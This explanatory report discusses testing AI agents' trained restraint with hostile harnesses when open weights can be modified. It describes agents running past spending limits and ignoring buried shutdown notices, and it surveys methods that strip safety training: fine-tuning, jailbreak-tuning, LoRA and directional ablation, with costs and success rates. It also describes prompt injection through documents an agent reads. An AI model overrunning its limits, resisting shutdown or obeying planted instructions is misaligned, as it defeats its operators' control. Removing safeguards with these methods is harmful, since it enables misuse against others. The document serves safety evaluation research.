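# Testing AI restraint with hostile harnesses when the model's weights can be modified

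## What a harness can change and what access to the weights can change

After a large language model has learned to continue text, developers train it further to shape its behavior. This training can teach the model restraint, such as stopping when it has done enough, leaving alone resources the task does not need, and accepting shutdown. Developers can then test that restraint by running the model inside a hostile harness, which is software written to make the restraint fail. The test does not change the model's weights. But once a developer publishes the weights for download, anyone with suitable hardware can change them, and people disagree about how much a test of the original model is then worth.

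### The model and the software around it

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different aspects of its input. Training sets these numbers, billions of them in a large model, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Anyone can download the file of weights for an open-weight model and run it.

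Activations are the numbers that a model computes from its weights while it processes a particular text. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then uses its weights to calculate numbers to add to the list. The model uses the list after the last layer to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The activations are the intermediate lists, which change with every input, whereas the weights are the same for every user and prompt.

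A model on its own only returns text, so a developer who wants it to act puts it inside a harness, also called a scaffold. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a harness as software that reads the task, assembles the prompt, defines the tools, executes the model's calls to them and determines when the work is finished. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the harness as the fixed part of an agent that is not weights. The harness makes a large difference even to ordinary work. With the same small model on the same machine, Wang and Huang measured a score of 0.821 under their own harness and 0.271 under the strongest rival.

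Regulators and courts have had trouble separating a model from the system around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic and official definitions and found them inconsistent. It proposed that the model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture, and that the system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. It also recounts a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application, AlienChat, over obscene output. The court faulted the developers' system rather than the underlying model, because components around the model had elicited the output.

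Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples, which changes its weights. Developers use it to teach models both restraint and refusal. Anyone who has the weights can also use it to strengthen or weaken either one.

### Restraint, refusal and an agent that earns money

Refusal, which means declining a request judged harmful, is fairly easy to observe. Arditi and colleagues gave models 100 harmful instructions and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". They also scored whether each reply was actually harmful. Trained restraint is a learned disposition to limit how a goal is pursued. If it appears at all, it appears while the model is doing a task it rightly agreed to do.

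Suppose an operator tells an agent to earn money online and runs it in a loop with no stopping condition. The harness sends the model the task and a record of events so far. The model replies with an action. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record, and calls the model again. The developer has trained the model to stop once it has earned a set sum (say $1,000), to ask before it opens any account, and to accept shutdown.

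Earning money is a permitted task, so the agent has no reason to refuse it. An agent might refuse to write a fraudulent email but keep earning long after it has reached 1,000 dollars, or stop at exactly 1,000 dollars but write the email for anyone who asked. This limits how far the published evidence applies to the earning agent, since most measurements in this field concern harmful requests or dangerous knowledge, and its task involves neither.

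A hostile harness puts pressure on the agent's limits without changing the model's weights. When the agent says "I have reached the target", the harness might call it again and tell it to continue. It might leave the running total out of the record, so that the agent learns its balance only if it asks, or bury the shutdown notice in a long page of tool output. None of this requires unusual software. Because small models often report success too early, Wang and Huang built their harness to reject a model's claim that it has finished if executable checks on the work fail. With a check that can never succeed, the same mechanism would press the earning agent to go on past its limit.

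A harness can impose limits on a model as well as attack them. *SHE* (2026), a paper on safer harnesses, lists enforcing permissions among a harness's functions. For example, a harness that shuts itself down at 1,000 dollars limits any model to that sum, regardless of the model's training. A test of trained restraint has to leave out such outside limits, because otherwise it measures the effect of the harness rather than the training.

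### What each deployer controls

A deployer is a person or organisation that runs a model, whether or not they built it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of sharing a model from fully closed to fully open. Four of these levels are relevant to the earning agent, and they differ in what the deployer can access.

| Level of access | Prompts | Harness | Weights and activations | Filters around the model |
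|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted application, such as a chatbot | Yes | No | No | No |
| Programming interface to a hosted model | Yes | Yes | No | No, the provider runs them |
| Fine-tuning through the provider | Yes | Yes | Weights only, by submitting training examples | No, the provider runs them |
| Downloaded weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The filters in the last column are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* distinguishes safeguards built into the model from safeguards released alongside it, and describes the latter as trivial to disable. The person running the model can just not run the filter. Filters are still useful, for instance against accidental harm. But a developer who tests the earning agent with a filter has tested a configuration that someone with the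 weights doesn't have to keep.

Fine-tuning through a provider falls between harness access and weight access. The customer never sees the weights but changes them by submitting training examples. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that this can override safeguards even in hosted models. The provider still keeps the altered model on its own machines, where it can monitor use and close accounts.

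The line between using a harness and having access to the weights should be drawn at whether someone can intervene in the model's computation, even if they leave the stored file unchanged. Arditi and colleagues studied directional ablation, which removes from a model's activations the one direction that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. They showed that doing this while the model runs is mathematically equivalent to permanently editing the weights, so the two versions bypass refusal to the same degree. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) intervened in the running model this way in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* A deployer can therefore run what amounts to a modified model from a file identical to the developer's release, and comparing the files would not reveal the change. The deployer needs access to the weights to do this, because only someone who runs the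 computation can intervene in it. A hosted user can't do so through any harness, because they can only send and receive text.

Whether someone can modify a model's weights depends on whether they have a copy, not on whether the model is open or closed. Somebody who uses an open-weight model on another company's servers has only a hosted user's controls, while a thief who copied a closed model's weights could also modify them. (Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.) Publishing weights differs from hosting a model because it cannot be undone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. The company reverted an update to its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluation found it excessively sycophantic. It could not do the same for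 gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

### How the two worst cases are related

In a hostile-harness test, the evaluator leaves the weights unchanged and looks for a harness under which the model misbehaves. In a modified-model test, the evaluator first removes the model's safeguards. If someone who holds the weights can build any harness the evaluator can, they can also produce any misbehavior that the hostile-harness test finds.

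Write F(h, m) for the share of runs in which the earning agent breaks one of its limits, given harness h and modification m. Among the modifications open to a holder of the weights is the trivial one, m₀, which changes nothing. A search over all pairs of harness and modification therefore includes every pair in which the modification is m₀, and the maximum of a larger set cannot be smaller than the maximum of a part of it:

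max over h and m of F(h, m) ≥ max over h of F(h, m₀)

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are only four harnesses and one modification worth considering.

| Harness | Failures, unmodified model | Failures, modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain endless loop | 2% | 60% |
| Loop that tells the agent to continue when it stops | 5% | 70% |
| Loop that also omits the running total | 9% | 85% |
| Loop that also buries the shutdown notice | 20% | 90% |

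The model's worst failure rate is 20 per cent across the harnesses alone and 90 per cent when the weights can also be modified. If the developer's rule is to release the model only when its worst failure rate across harnesses is below 10 per cent, the model fails under the fourth harness. That result also applies to anyone who holds the weights, because they can run the unmodified model in the same harness and get the same 20 per cent. If the limit is 25 per cent instead, the model passes, but that result doesn't apply to holders of the weights, because they can modify the model and raise the failure rate to 90 per cent.

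The inequality holds even when a modification lowers the failure rate. A crude modification might leave the agent too incompetent to earn or overspend anything, with a failure rate near zero, but the worst case would remain at 20 per cent because the holder still has the original. The inequality also doesn't determine the size of the gap, and the 70 points here come from invented figures. If no modification could weaken the agent's restraint while leaving it useful, the gap would vanish and a pass would be equally good evidence for released and hosted weights. The worst case also doesn't measure how many deployers would do what it shows to be possible.

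The relation holds between true maxima, which no evaluator has in practice. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so a search over prompts can only establish that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst behaviour found. An evaluator who tried only the first three harnesses in the table would report 9 per cent when the true maximum was 20. Searches over modifications are also incomplete, so a thorough search over inputs can find worse behaviour than a thin search over modifications.

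Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of one open-weight model in which training had suppressed hazardous biological knowledge, and tried to recover that knowledge. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 versions. Against a proprietary prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60. In the remaining cases, the prompt attack recovered more. Tse and colleagues say simulated tampering provides upper bounds on what a downstream actor could extract. Strictly, a finite set of tampering attacks gives a lower bound, as prompt attacks do, though usually a higher one.

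Arditi and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests on an older model, Llama-2 70B, and their results show how the two kinds of change can combine. With the model's default system prompt in place (standing instructions that precede the user's text), the version with edited weights complied with 4.4 per cent of requests, while prompts optimised separately for each request succeeded on 36.0 per cent against the unedited version. When the researchers removed the system prompt, which is a change of harness, the edited version's compliance rose to 62.9 per cent. An evaluator who had modified the weights but kept the standard prompt would have badly underestimated what someone holding the weights could get. Since neither a search over harnesses nor a search over weight changes is complete, it is sensible to treat the higher of the two compliance rates as a minimum for released weights, and to run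 hostile harnesses around the modified model as well.

There are three views on how useful harness tests are once a model's weights are public. The first is that they are uninformative about released weights, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards being tested. The attacks in *TamperBench* (2026) did this to all 21 open-weight models in the benchmark while leaving them useful. The second is that the tests matter for everyone who runs the model unmodified, because a new harness can change a model's conduct without changing its weights. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) found this in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* when they gave scientific agents harmful chemistry requests. The third is that developers should test the modified model instead. Casper and colleagues and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both treat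 tests under malicious fine-tuning as necessary for judging the worst that an open-weight model could do.

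## The view that harness tests say nothing about released weights

Someone who wants a model to misbehave will normally use the easiest method. A user of a hosted model has to find a prompt or harness that defeats the model's training, but someone who has downloaded the weights can modify the model instead. There is a good deal of evidence that modifying it is quick and cheap and leaves it about as capable as before. If that is right, tests with hostile harnesses measure the model's resistance to a method that nobody with the weights needs to use.

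A hosted user who wants the model to misbehave has to find a harness that makes it do so. Someone who holds the weights can either do that or modify the weights to the same effect, and so pays only the lower of the two costs. In an invented example, modifying the weights costs 50 dollars, and better training raises the cost of finding a harness from 100 dollars to 10,000. The hosted user then pays a hundred times as much, but the holder of the weights still pays 50 dollars. Better training would raise the holder's cost only if modifying the weights cost more than 100 dollars.

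The view therefore depends entirely on W being low. It also applies only to tests the model passes, because if the unmodified model fails a test, anyone who downloads it gets a model with the same failure.

### The "evil twin"

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, have expressed this view in two publications. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that, until someone finds safeguards that survive tampering, companies and policymakers should treat the release of any fine-tunable model as the release of its "evil twin" too. The twin is "equally capable as the original model, and usable for any malicious purpose" within its capabilities. In an earlier post, *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) asked risk assessors to assume that "refusal is illusory" and that the model will help with any request as well as it can.

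Others reached the same position. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, concluded from their experiments that safety training does not effectively prevent misuse once a developer has released the weights. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, wrote in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel* (2026) that a technology is "insecure by construction" if a determined individual can strip its protections over a weekend.

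FAR.AI's claim covers both downloadable models and hosted models that customers can fine-tune, but only a hosting provider can enforce a filter on outputs. *Illusory Safety* acknowledges that even a simple filter would have protected the hosted models against the attacks Murphy and colleagues used.

All these writers discuss harmful requests, but their argument also applies to the earning agent. An operator who wanted it to ignore its limit of 1,000 dollars would not bother to hide the running total or bury the shutdown notice, because a little further training could remove the limit itself. The claim about further training is an inference, because the measurements that follow test only refusal.

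### Why a little training undoes refusal

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection that includes writing about weapons, fraud and malicious code. Safety training comes later and uses far less data. It changes how the model responds to harmful requests but does not delete the knowledge needed to answer them.

Fine-tuning can reverse that change because it is the same kind of process. It takes pairs of requests and replies and adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable, in the same way whether the replies are refusals or instructions for a crime. For weights θ and example pairs of a request u and a reply a, the training objective is to find a change Δθ that minimises the sum of −log p(a | u; θ + Δθ).

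The clearest sign that the knowledge survives safety training comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned two models on 10 harmless examples that only taught them to take on the identity of an obedient agent. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of replies with the top score rose from 0 to 87.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0 to as much as 72.1 per cent for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Ten harmless examples cannot have taught the models about malware and fraud, so the models must have had that knowledge already.

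That experiment also illustrates the case against harness tests. The researchers used the same prompt, which told the model to be absolutely obedient, before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, neither model gave any replies that received the top harmfulness score. An evaluator who tried that prompt on the original models would have recorded a pass, but that result no longer held after fine-tuning on ten examples.

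One explanation for why so few examples suffice is that safety training mostly shapes how a reply begins. Refusals tend to open with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that making base models, which have had no safety training, start their replies with such a phrase considerably narrowed the gap in harmfulness between them and safety-trained models. Text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to grant the request, and a base model has already learned this from ordinary writing. Safety training can therefore produce good scores while changing little beyond the first few words. If further training restores a compliant opening, the model then continues as it would have without safety training.

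The refusals may be fragile for another reason. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) points out that a model trained on fixed refusals gives nearly the same reply to very different harmful requests, and that these replies have little in common with the rest of what it has learned to write. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews related findings, including that refusal depends on a small fraction of a model's neurons. It also recounts a theoretical argument that later training erodes what a model learned from a small dataset faster than what it learned from a large one. Safety datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so the model tends to revert toward its pretrained behaviour.

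Research on the internals of models is consistent with this account. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning disturbs the internal structure behind refusal, especially in the middle and later layers. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) notes that a model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites a study in which a common form of preference training taught a model to bypass its capacity for toxic text without removing it. Anyone who wants to use that capacity therefore only has to undo the bypass.

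### What removal cost in 2023 and 2024

The view took hold because of early cost figures, which come from models that are now long out of date. In their most direct experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10 explicitly harmful examples. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies that received the top harmfulness score rose from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent, and the fine-tuning cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3 to 50.0 per cent with 10 examples and to 80.3 per cent with 50. Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training had made only "relatively surface-level changes" to the models.

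They also found that people could make a model less safe without meaning to. After fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions and helpful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent, and Llama-2-7b-Chat's rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. A company that customises a released model for an innocent purpose may therefore end up with one that behaves differently from the model the developer tested.

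Lermen and colleagues modified a larger model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, with a single GPU and a budget under 200 dollars. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer that computed Wx from its weights W and input x now computes Wx + BAx, where the trained matrices B and A together hold far fewer numbers than W. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the modified one refused 5. The modified model scored 0.63 on a broad test of knowledge, against 0.62 for the original, so this test showed no loss of knowledge.

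Lermen and colleagues also compared this with a simple jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safety training. On a separate set of 520 harmful instructions, the original Llama 2-Chat models still refused between 35 and 55 per cent of the time when given the jailbreak. The modified 7B and 70B models, given the same prompt, refused none of the instructions.

The cost had fallen to less than 2.50 dollars by the following year, when *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safety training of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes. It estimates that such a job took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The result was a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone could attach to their own copy of the model. This matters for the argument from the cheapest route because W is the cost only for the first person to remove the training, and everyone after that only has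 to download a small file.

### Jailbreak-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmful examples alone often removed safeguards only partly or made the model's answers worse. Jailbreak-tuning, which Murphy, Bowen and colleagues presented in 2025, combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak. The attacker adds jailbreak text to the harmful training examples, which teaches the model to give way to that kind of jailbreak, and then includes the same kind of text in each request to the finished model. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy and colleagues suggested that this works because it concentrates the training on one weak point.

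The main experiment separated the effects of training and prompting. The researchers tried ten combinations on seven hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including jailbreaks on untouched models, fine-tuning with no jailbreak, fine-tuning with a jailbreak added only afterwards, and jailbreak-tuning. Each fine-tuning run used 100 harmful examples. A benchmark of 60 harmful prompts scored the replies from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

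Jailbreaks had limited effect on models that had not been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples without a jailbreak gave a score of about 0.35, and adding an innocuous style instruction to both the examples and the requests raised it to 0.7 or more. The variant whose jailbreak text stressed helpfulness scored close to the maximum on every model. Three of the four OpenAI models kept roughly their original scores on a general knowledge test after jailbreak-tuning, while GPT-4.1 mini scored lower after every type of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a hosted model cost about 50 dollars on average. Murphy and colleagues needed about 15 minutes for fine-tuning on open-weight models.

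The smaller runs on two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, are more relevant to released weights. In these runs, Murphy and colleagues used as few as 10 harmful examples. Every method produced similarly harmful models when there was plenty of training, but the jailbreak variants produced more harmful ones when training was scarce, which matters for an attacker with limited resources. *Illusory Safety* tests a larger, 70-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. It went from almost complete refusal to a harmfulness score above 80 per cent. For the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the post reports results from jailbreak prompts only.

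An "evil twin" that scores well on willingness is not always as capable as its sibling. One version of the 70-billion-parameter model scored above 93 per cent and refused only 1.7 per cent of requests, but when Murphy and colleagues read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers had become much worse. They therefore reported the lower-scoring version, whose answers they had also read.

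Another jailbreak-tuning result is in tension with the claim that harness tests provide no information about released weights. The jailbreak prompts that were most effective against the unmodified models also tended to produce the most harmful models when used in fine-tuning. Murphy and colleagues warn that they have few data points, especially for prompts that worked well without fine-tuning. If the correlation holds, searching over prompts gives a developer some idea of which fine-tuning attacks would be most harmful, even if it badly understates how harmful they would be.

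### Directional ablation

Directional ablation removes refusal without any training. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and averaged its activations over each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction along which the activations differ between the two sets. They computed this difference at many points in the model and kept the one that best controlled refusal. The refusal direction r is that difference scaled to length 1.

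Ablation then deletes from each activation h whatever part of it lies along r:

h' = h − (r·h)r

The dot product r·h measures how far h extends in the direction r. For example, if h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then r·h = 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, and h' = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). The first coordinate, which carried the signal to refuse, is now zero, and the second is unchanged.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and r usually has nonzero values in many of them. With r = (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, the same h gives r·h = 5 and h' = (0, 0), because h lies entirely along r. Ablation removes refusal and anything else that lies along r, so a badly chosen r can damage the model.

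The equivalent permanent edit applies the same subtraction to every weight matrix whose output is added to the activations. If none of these outputs has a component along r, their sum doesn't have one either.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Deleting r made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Edited versions of three Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba complied with 78 to 84 per cent of 159 harmful requests, compared with less than 10 per cent for the originals.

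The method cost under 5 dollars in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model and needed no examples of harmful answers. The edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on a test of general knowledge (79.9 before) and 90.8 on school mathematics (91.2 before). Truthfulness scores fell consistently, in this model from 61.8 to 59.5, which suggests that the edit affects more than refusal. Arditi and colleagues say that their findings might not apply to larger or later models. They also leave open whether r represents refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger".

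They also measured what a prompt attack does inside the smallest Qwen model. Appending a certain string of characters to a harmful request made the model comply, and it suppressed the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request. This is weak evidence because it comes from one string on one model, but it suggests that an attack through the input and an edit to the weights can exploit the same weakness. That might explain the correlation in the jailbreak-tuning results.

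### Newer models under a fixed budget

Developers have changed their training methods since 2024, and a researcher who created a newer removal method has reported that directional ablation increasingly fails on recent models. Young tested this in November 2026 by trying to remove refusal from five pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer release. He used three direction-based methods (four on the smallest pair) and one optimisation-based method, which adjusts the weights until the model processes harmful requests much as it does harmless ones, without estimating a direction. An automatic judge counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each edited model still refused. These prompts came from different collections than the one he used to search for the edits, though 44 of them exactly or nearly matched a prompt in it.

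The table shows the change from the older to the newer release in percentage points, with the direction-based methods averaged. The last two columns show the method that left the least refusal in each model.

| Older and newer release | Change, direction-based | Change, optimisation-based | Least refusal left, older | Least refusal left, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9% | 14.0% |
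| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7% | 18.0% |

After direction-based removal, newer releases kept between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than older ones. This refutes the idea that any removal method works with little effort on any model. On Gemma-4-31B, the simplest direction-based edit failed to reduce refusal, which was 89.3 per cent in the original and 90.1 per cent after the edit.

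But an attacker can try several methods and keep whichever works, and the optimisation-based method left the same Gemma model refusing 0.6 per cent of prompts. In the OLMo pair, the 37-point rise shrinks to about 7 points if the attacker can choose the best method for each model. For harness tests to be uninformative, an attacker needs only one method per model that works and takes little compute, and for most of these ten models Young found one that left little refusal.

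The differences between releases are also noisy. When Young repeated the search on the smallest pair from a different random starting point, the refusal rate remaining after editing changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. Only the direction-based rise in the OLMo pair exceeded this variation under both of the ways he modelled it. In three pairs, the newer model already refused 13 to 18 points more than its predecessor before editing, which accounts for some of the increases.

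Some refusal remained after Young's searches, but each search tried only 100 candidate edits, and Young chose only among those that kept the model's first-word predictions on harmless prompts close to the original's. An attacker can keep the best result and run more trials, let the model differ more from the original, or switch methods, so Young calls the remaining refusal "an upper bound, not a floor".

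Young also tested eight modified versions that members of the public had already released, and four of them refused less often than his own best edit of the same model. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4 per cent of the prompts, while the model refused 14.0 per cent after his best edit. For Olmo-3.1-32B the figures were 0.7 and 10.8 per cent. The average capability of these versions changed by less than 1 point.

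The searches also used little compute. On the models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, the median search took 18 minutes on one GPU for a direction-based method and 81 minutes for the optimisation-based one. Young did not test fine-tuning attacks, so a model that withstood every edit he tried might still lose its restraint after fine-tuning on a few harmful examples.

However, he also found that a second automatic judge classed only about three quarters of the non-refusals from the edited larger models as harmful. A model can stop refusing and still give an answer that is no use to an attacker, so a low refusal rate makes removal look somewhat more complete than it is.

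These ten models were ordinary releases. Developers might raise W by training a model specifically to resist tampering, although the attacks in *TamperBench* succeeded against both models with such defences and undefended ones.

### The largest open models

The dollar figures from Lermen, Badllama 3 and Arditi are all for models of about 70 billion parameters, and the largest open-weight models are many times bigger. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion parameters. Its successor Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on July 27, 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

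Hadley wrote in July that refusal is harder to remove from larger models, and that at the largest scale removal has uncertain results and can degrade performance. He also cited experiments that had achieved targeted removal on Kimi K2, and said that large open-weight systems had lost their safeguards within days of release. He wrote that it was "not publicly known" whether the newest of the very large releases would resist the same treatment.

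Young cites a comparison of 24 open models whose findings on size seem to conflict with the earlier account. How easily a model lost its refusal depended on its safety training and architecture and did not track its size. The two accounts are compatible if larger models take more resources to modify but their refusal is no more resistant to removal.

Most of the expense is hardware. Kimi K3 is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to the trade publication Forkast. The GPU that Young used has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 12 just to hold the file. Hadley accepts that this puts the model out of reach for someone with a home computer, but calls it "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because it disappears once somebody with enough hardware serves a stripped version to others.

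The model's size does little to make harness tests more useful for judging what someone who owns that hardware can do. They must run the model both to search for a hostile harness and to look for a refusal direction, so the cost of running it counts toward both H and W. Size does change the comparison for people without the hardware. They can still rent access to the unmodified Kimi K3 and build a harness around it, so H may be far below W for them. If the model passes tests with hostile harnesses, the result then measures an obstacle these people do face, at least until someone offers them a modified copy.

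## The view that harness tests matter for everyone who runs the model unmodified

The case against harness tests assumes a deployer who wants the model to misbehave. A deployer who wants it to behave has no reason to remove its restraint, however easy that is. But they still have to put the model in a harness to get work out of it, and the harness can change its behavior even though the weights stay the same. If the developer tested only the bare model, one prompt at a time, this deployer may run into failures that nobody looked for.

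Harness tests also matter when someone attacks someone else's agent. A fraudster who sends the earning agent a false invoice controls some of what the agent reads, but can't change the weights it runs on. If the model is open-weight, the fraudster can download a copy and practise on it, but modifying that copy doesn't change the victim's agent.

Let q be the share of runs that use modified weights. Let F₀ be the average failure rate of the unmodified model in the harnesses people actually use, and F₁ the average failure rate of modified versions. The overall failure rate is then

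(1 − q)F₀ + qF₁

Suppose, with invented figures, that q is 1 per cent, F₀ is 5 per cent and F₁ is 90 per cent. Unmodified models contribute 4.95 percentage points and modified ones 0.9, so more than four fifths of all failures come from people who run the model unmodified. This sum counts every failure as equally serious, but one deliberate misuse might do more damage than thousands of agents that earn slightly too much. The size of q depends on what deployers do in practice, which a later section discusses. This view concerns only F₀, and it needs evidence that a harness can change F₀ enough to matter.

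### Scientific agents and harmful chemistry requests

Lee and colleagues tested this by sending the same 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, each on its own and inside each of five harnesses built for scientific work. They sent the requests as written, then reworded them in two fixed ways (as a role-play and in the past tense), and finally used an adaptive attack that rewrote each request based on the model's earlier replies. A request counted as a success if at least one of three attempts produced an answer that automatic judges rated harmful.

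| Model | Direct request, bare model | Direct request, range over five harnesses | Adaptive attack, bare model | Adaptive attack, range over five harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 2% | 8–30% |

The rise from 2 to 72 per cent came from one harness, DrugAgent, with no jailbreak. Those figures count the best of three attempts, so they overstate how often a single request worked. The average success rate for single attempts rose from 1.3 to 50 per cent.

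Other harnesses left attack success rates unchanged or lowered them. With STELLA, a biomedical harness, the success rate of direct requests stayed the same on two models and fell by 2 points on the other two. With CACTUS, a chemistry harness, the success rate of past-tense requests fell by 6 to 14 points on all four models, and the adaptive attack's success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 56 to 36 per cent.

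The most striking contrast came from the adaptive attack on GPT-5.5, which worked on one request in 50 against the bare model and on 19 to 30 in 50 once the model was in a harness. But the bare model was not as safe as it looked under that attack, because putting the requests in the past tense worked on 26 per cent of them. For every model, a harness raised the highest success rate found across the four kinds of prompt, by 14 to 34 percentage points. That rate rose from 26 to 60 per cent for GPT-5.5, from 56 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.2, from 36 to 66 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna and from 16 to 30 per cent for GPT-6-Luna.

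Lee and colleagues could not identify what in the harnesses caused this. Loss of competence doesn't explain it, because although DrugAgent cut GPT-5.2's score on difficult science questions from 62 to 28 per cent, ChemToolAgent raised it to 68 per cent and still increased the success rate of direct requests from 2 to 20 per cent. Switching off the tools or the memory in two of the harnesses changed the adaptive attack's success rate by no more than 6 points. The cause might be the instructions a harness adds or the way it chains calls.

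Fewer refusals did not always mean more harm. DrugAgent cut GPT-6-Luna's explicit refusals of direct requests from 46 to 9 per cent, yet the average rate of harmful answers also fell, from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have reported a serious failure.

The experiment is small. Each request accounts for 2 percentage points, and the researchers ran the adaptive attack only once per combination. Differences of 4 or 6 points could therefore easily be noise, though a jump from one request to 30 could not. No chemist checked whether the answers would work. More importantly for this topic, OpenAI has not published the weights of any of the four models, so the results carry over to open-weight models only if harnesses affect both kinds in a similar way.

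### Open-weight models in different harnesses

There is some direct evidence that they do. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models in three general-purpose harnesses. Each of the 128 cases gave the agent a legitimate task and hid a malicious instruction in something it had to read, such as a message, a document or a setup guide. Like the fraudster with the false invoice, the attacker could not alter the model's weights or its system prompt. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

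| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

A deployer who compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw would conclude that they were equally safe. In Hermes, the attack succeeded nearly three times as often against DeepSeek-V4-Pro as against GLM-5.2. These figures reflect both the model's conduct and any protections in the harness. Bai and colleagues intend this because they regard safety as a joint property of model and harness. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, takes the same position and adds the environment as a third factor. A combined measure is right for a deployer choosing a product, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's training.

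The effect may grow as models improve. *V3AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, found that the choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. Lee and colleagues' results don't clearly show this pattern, since their newest model's responses to direct requests hardly changed in any harness.

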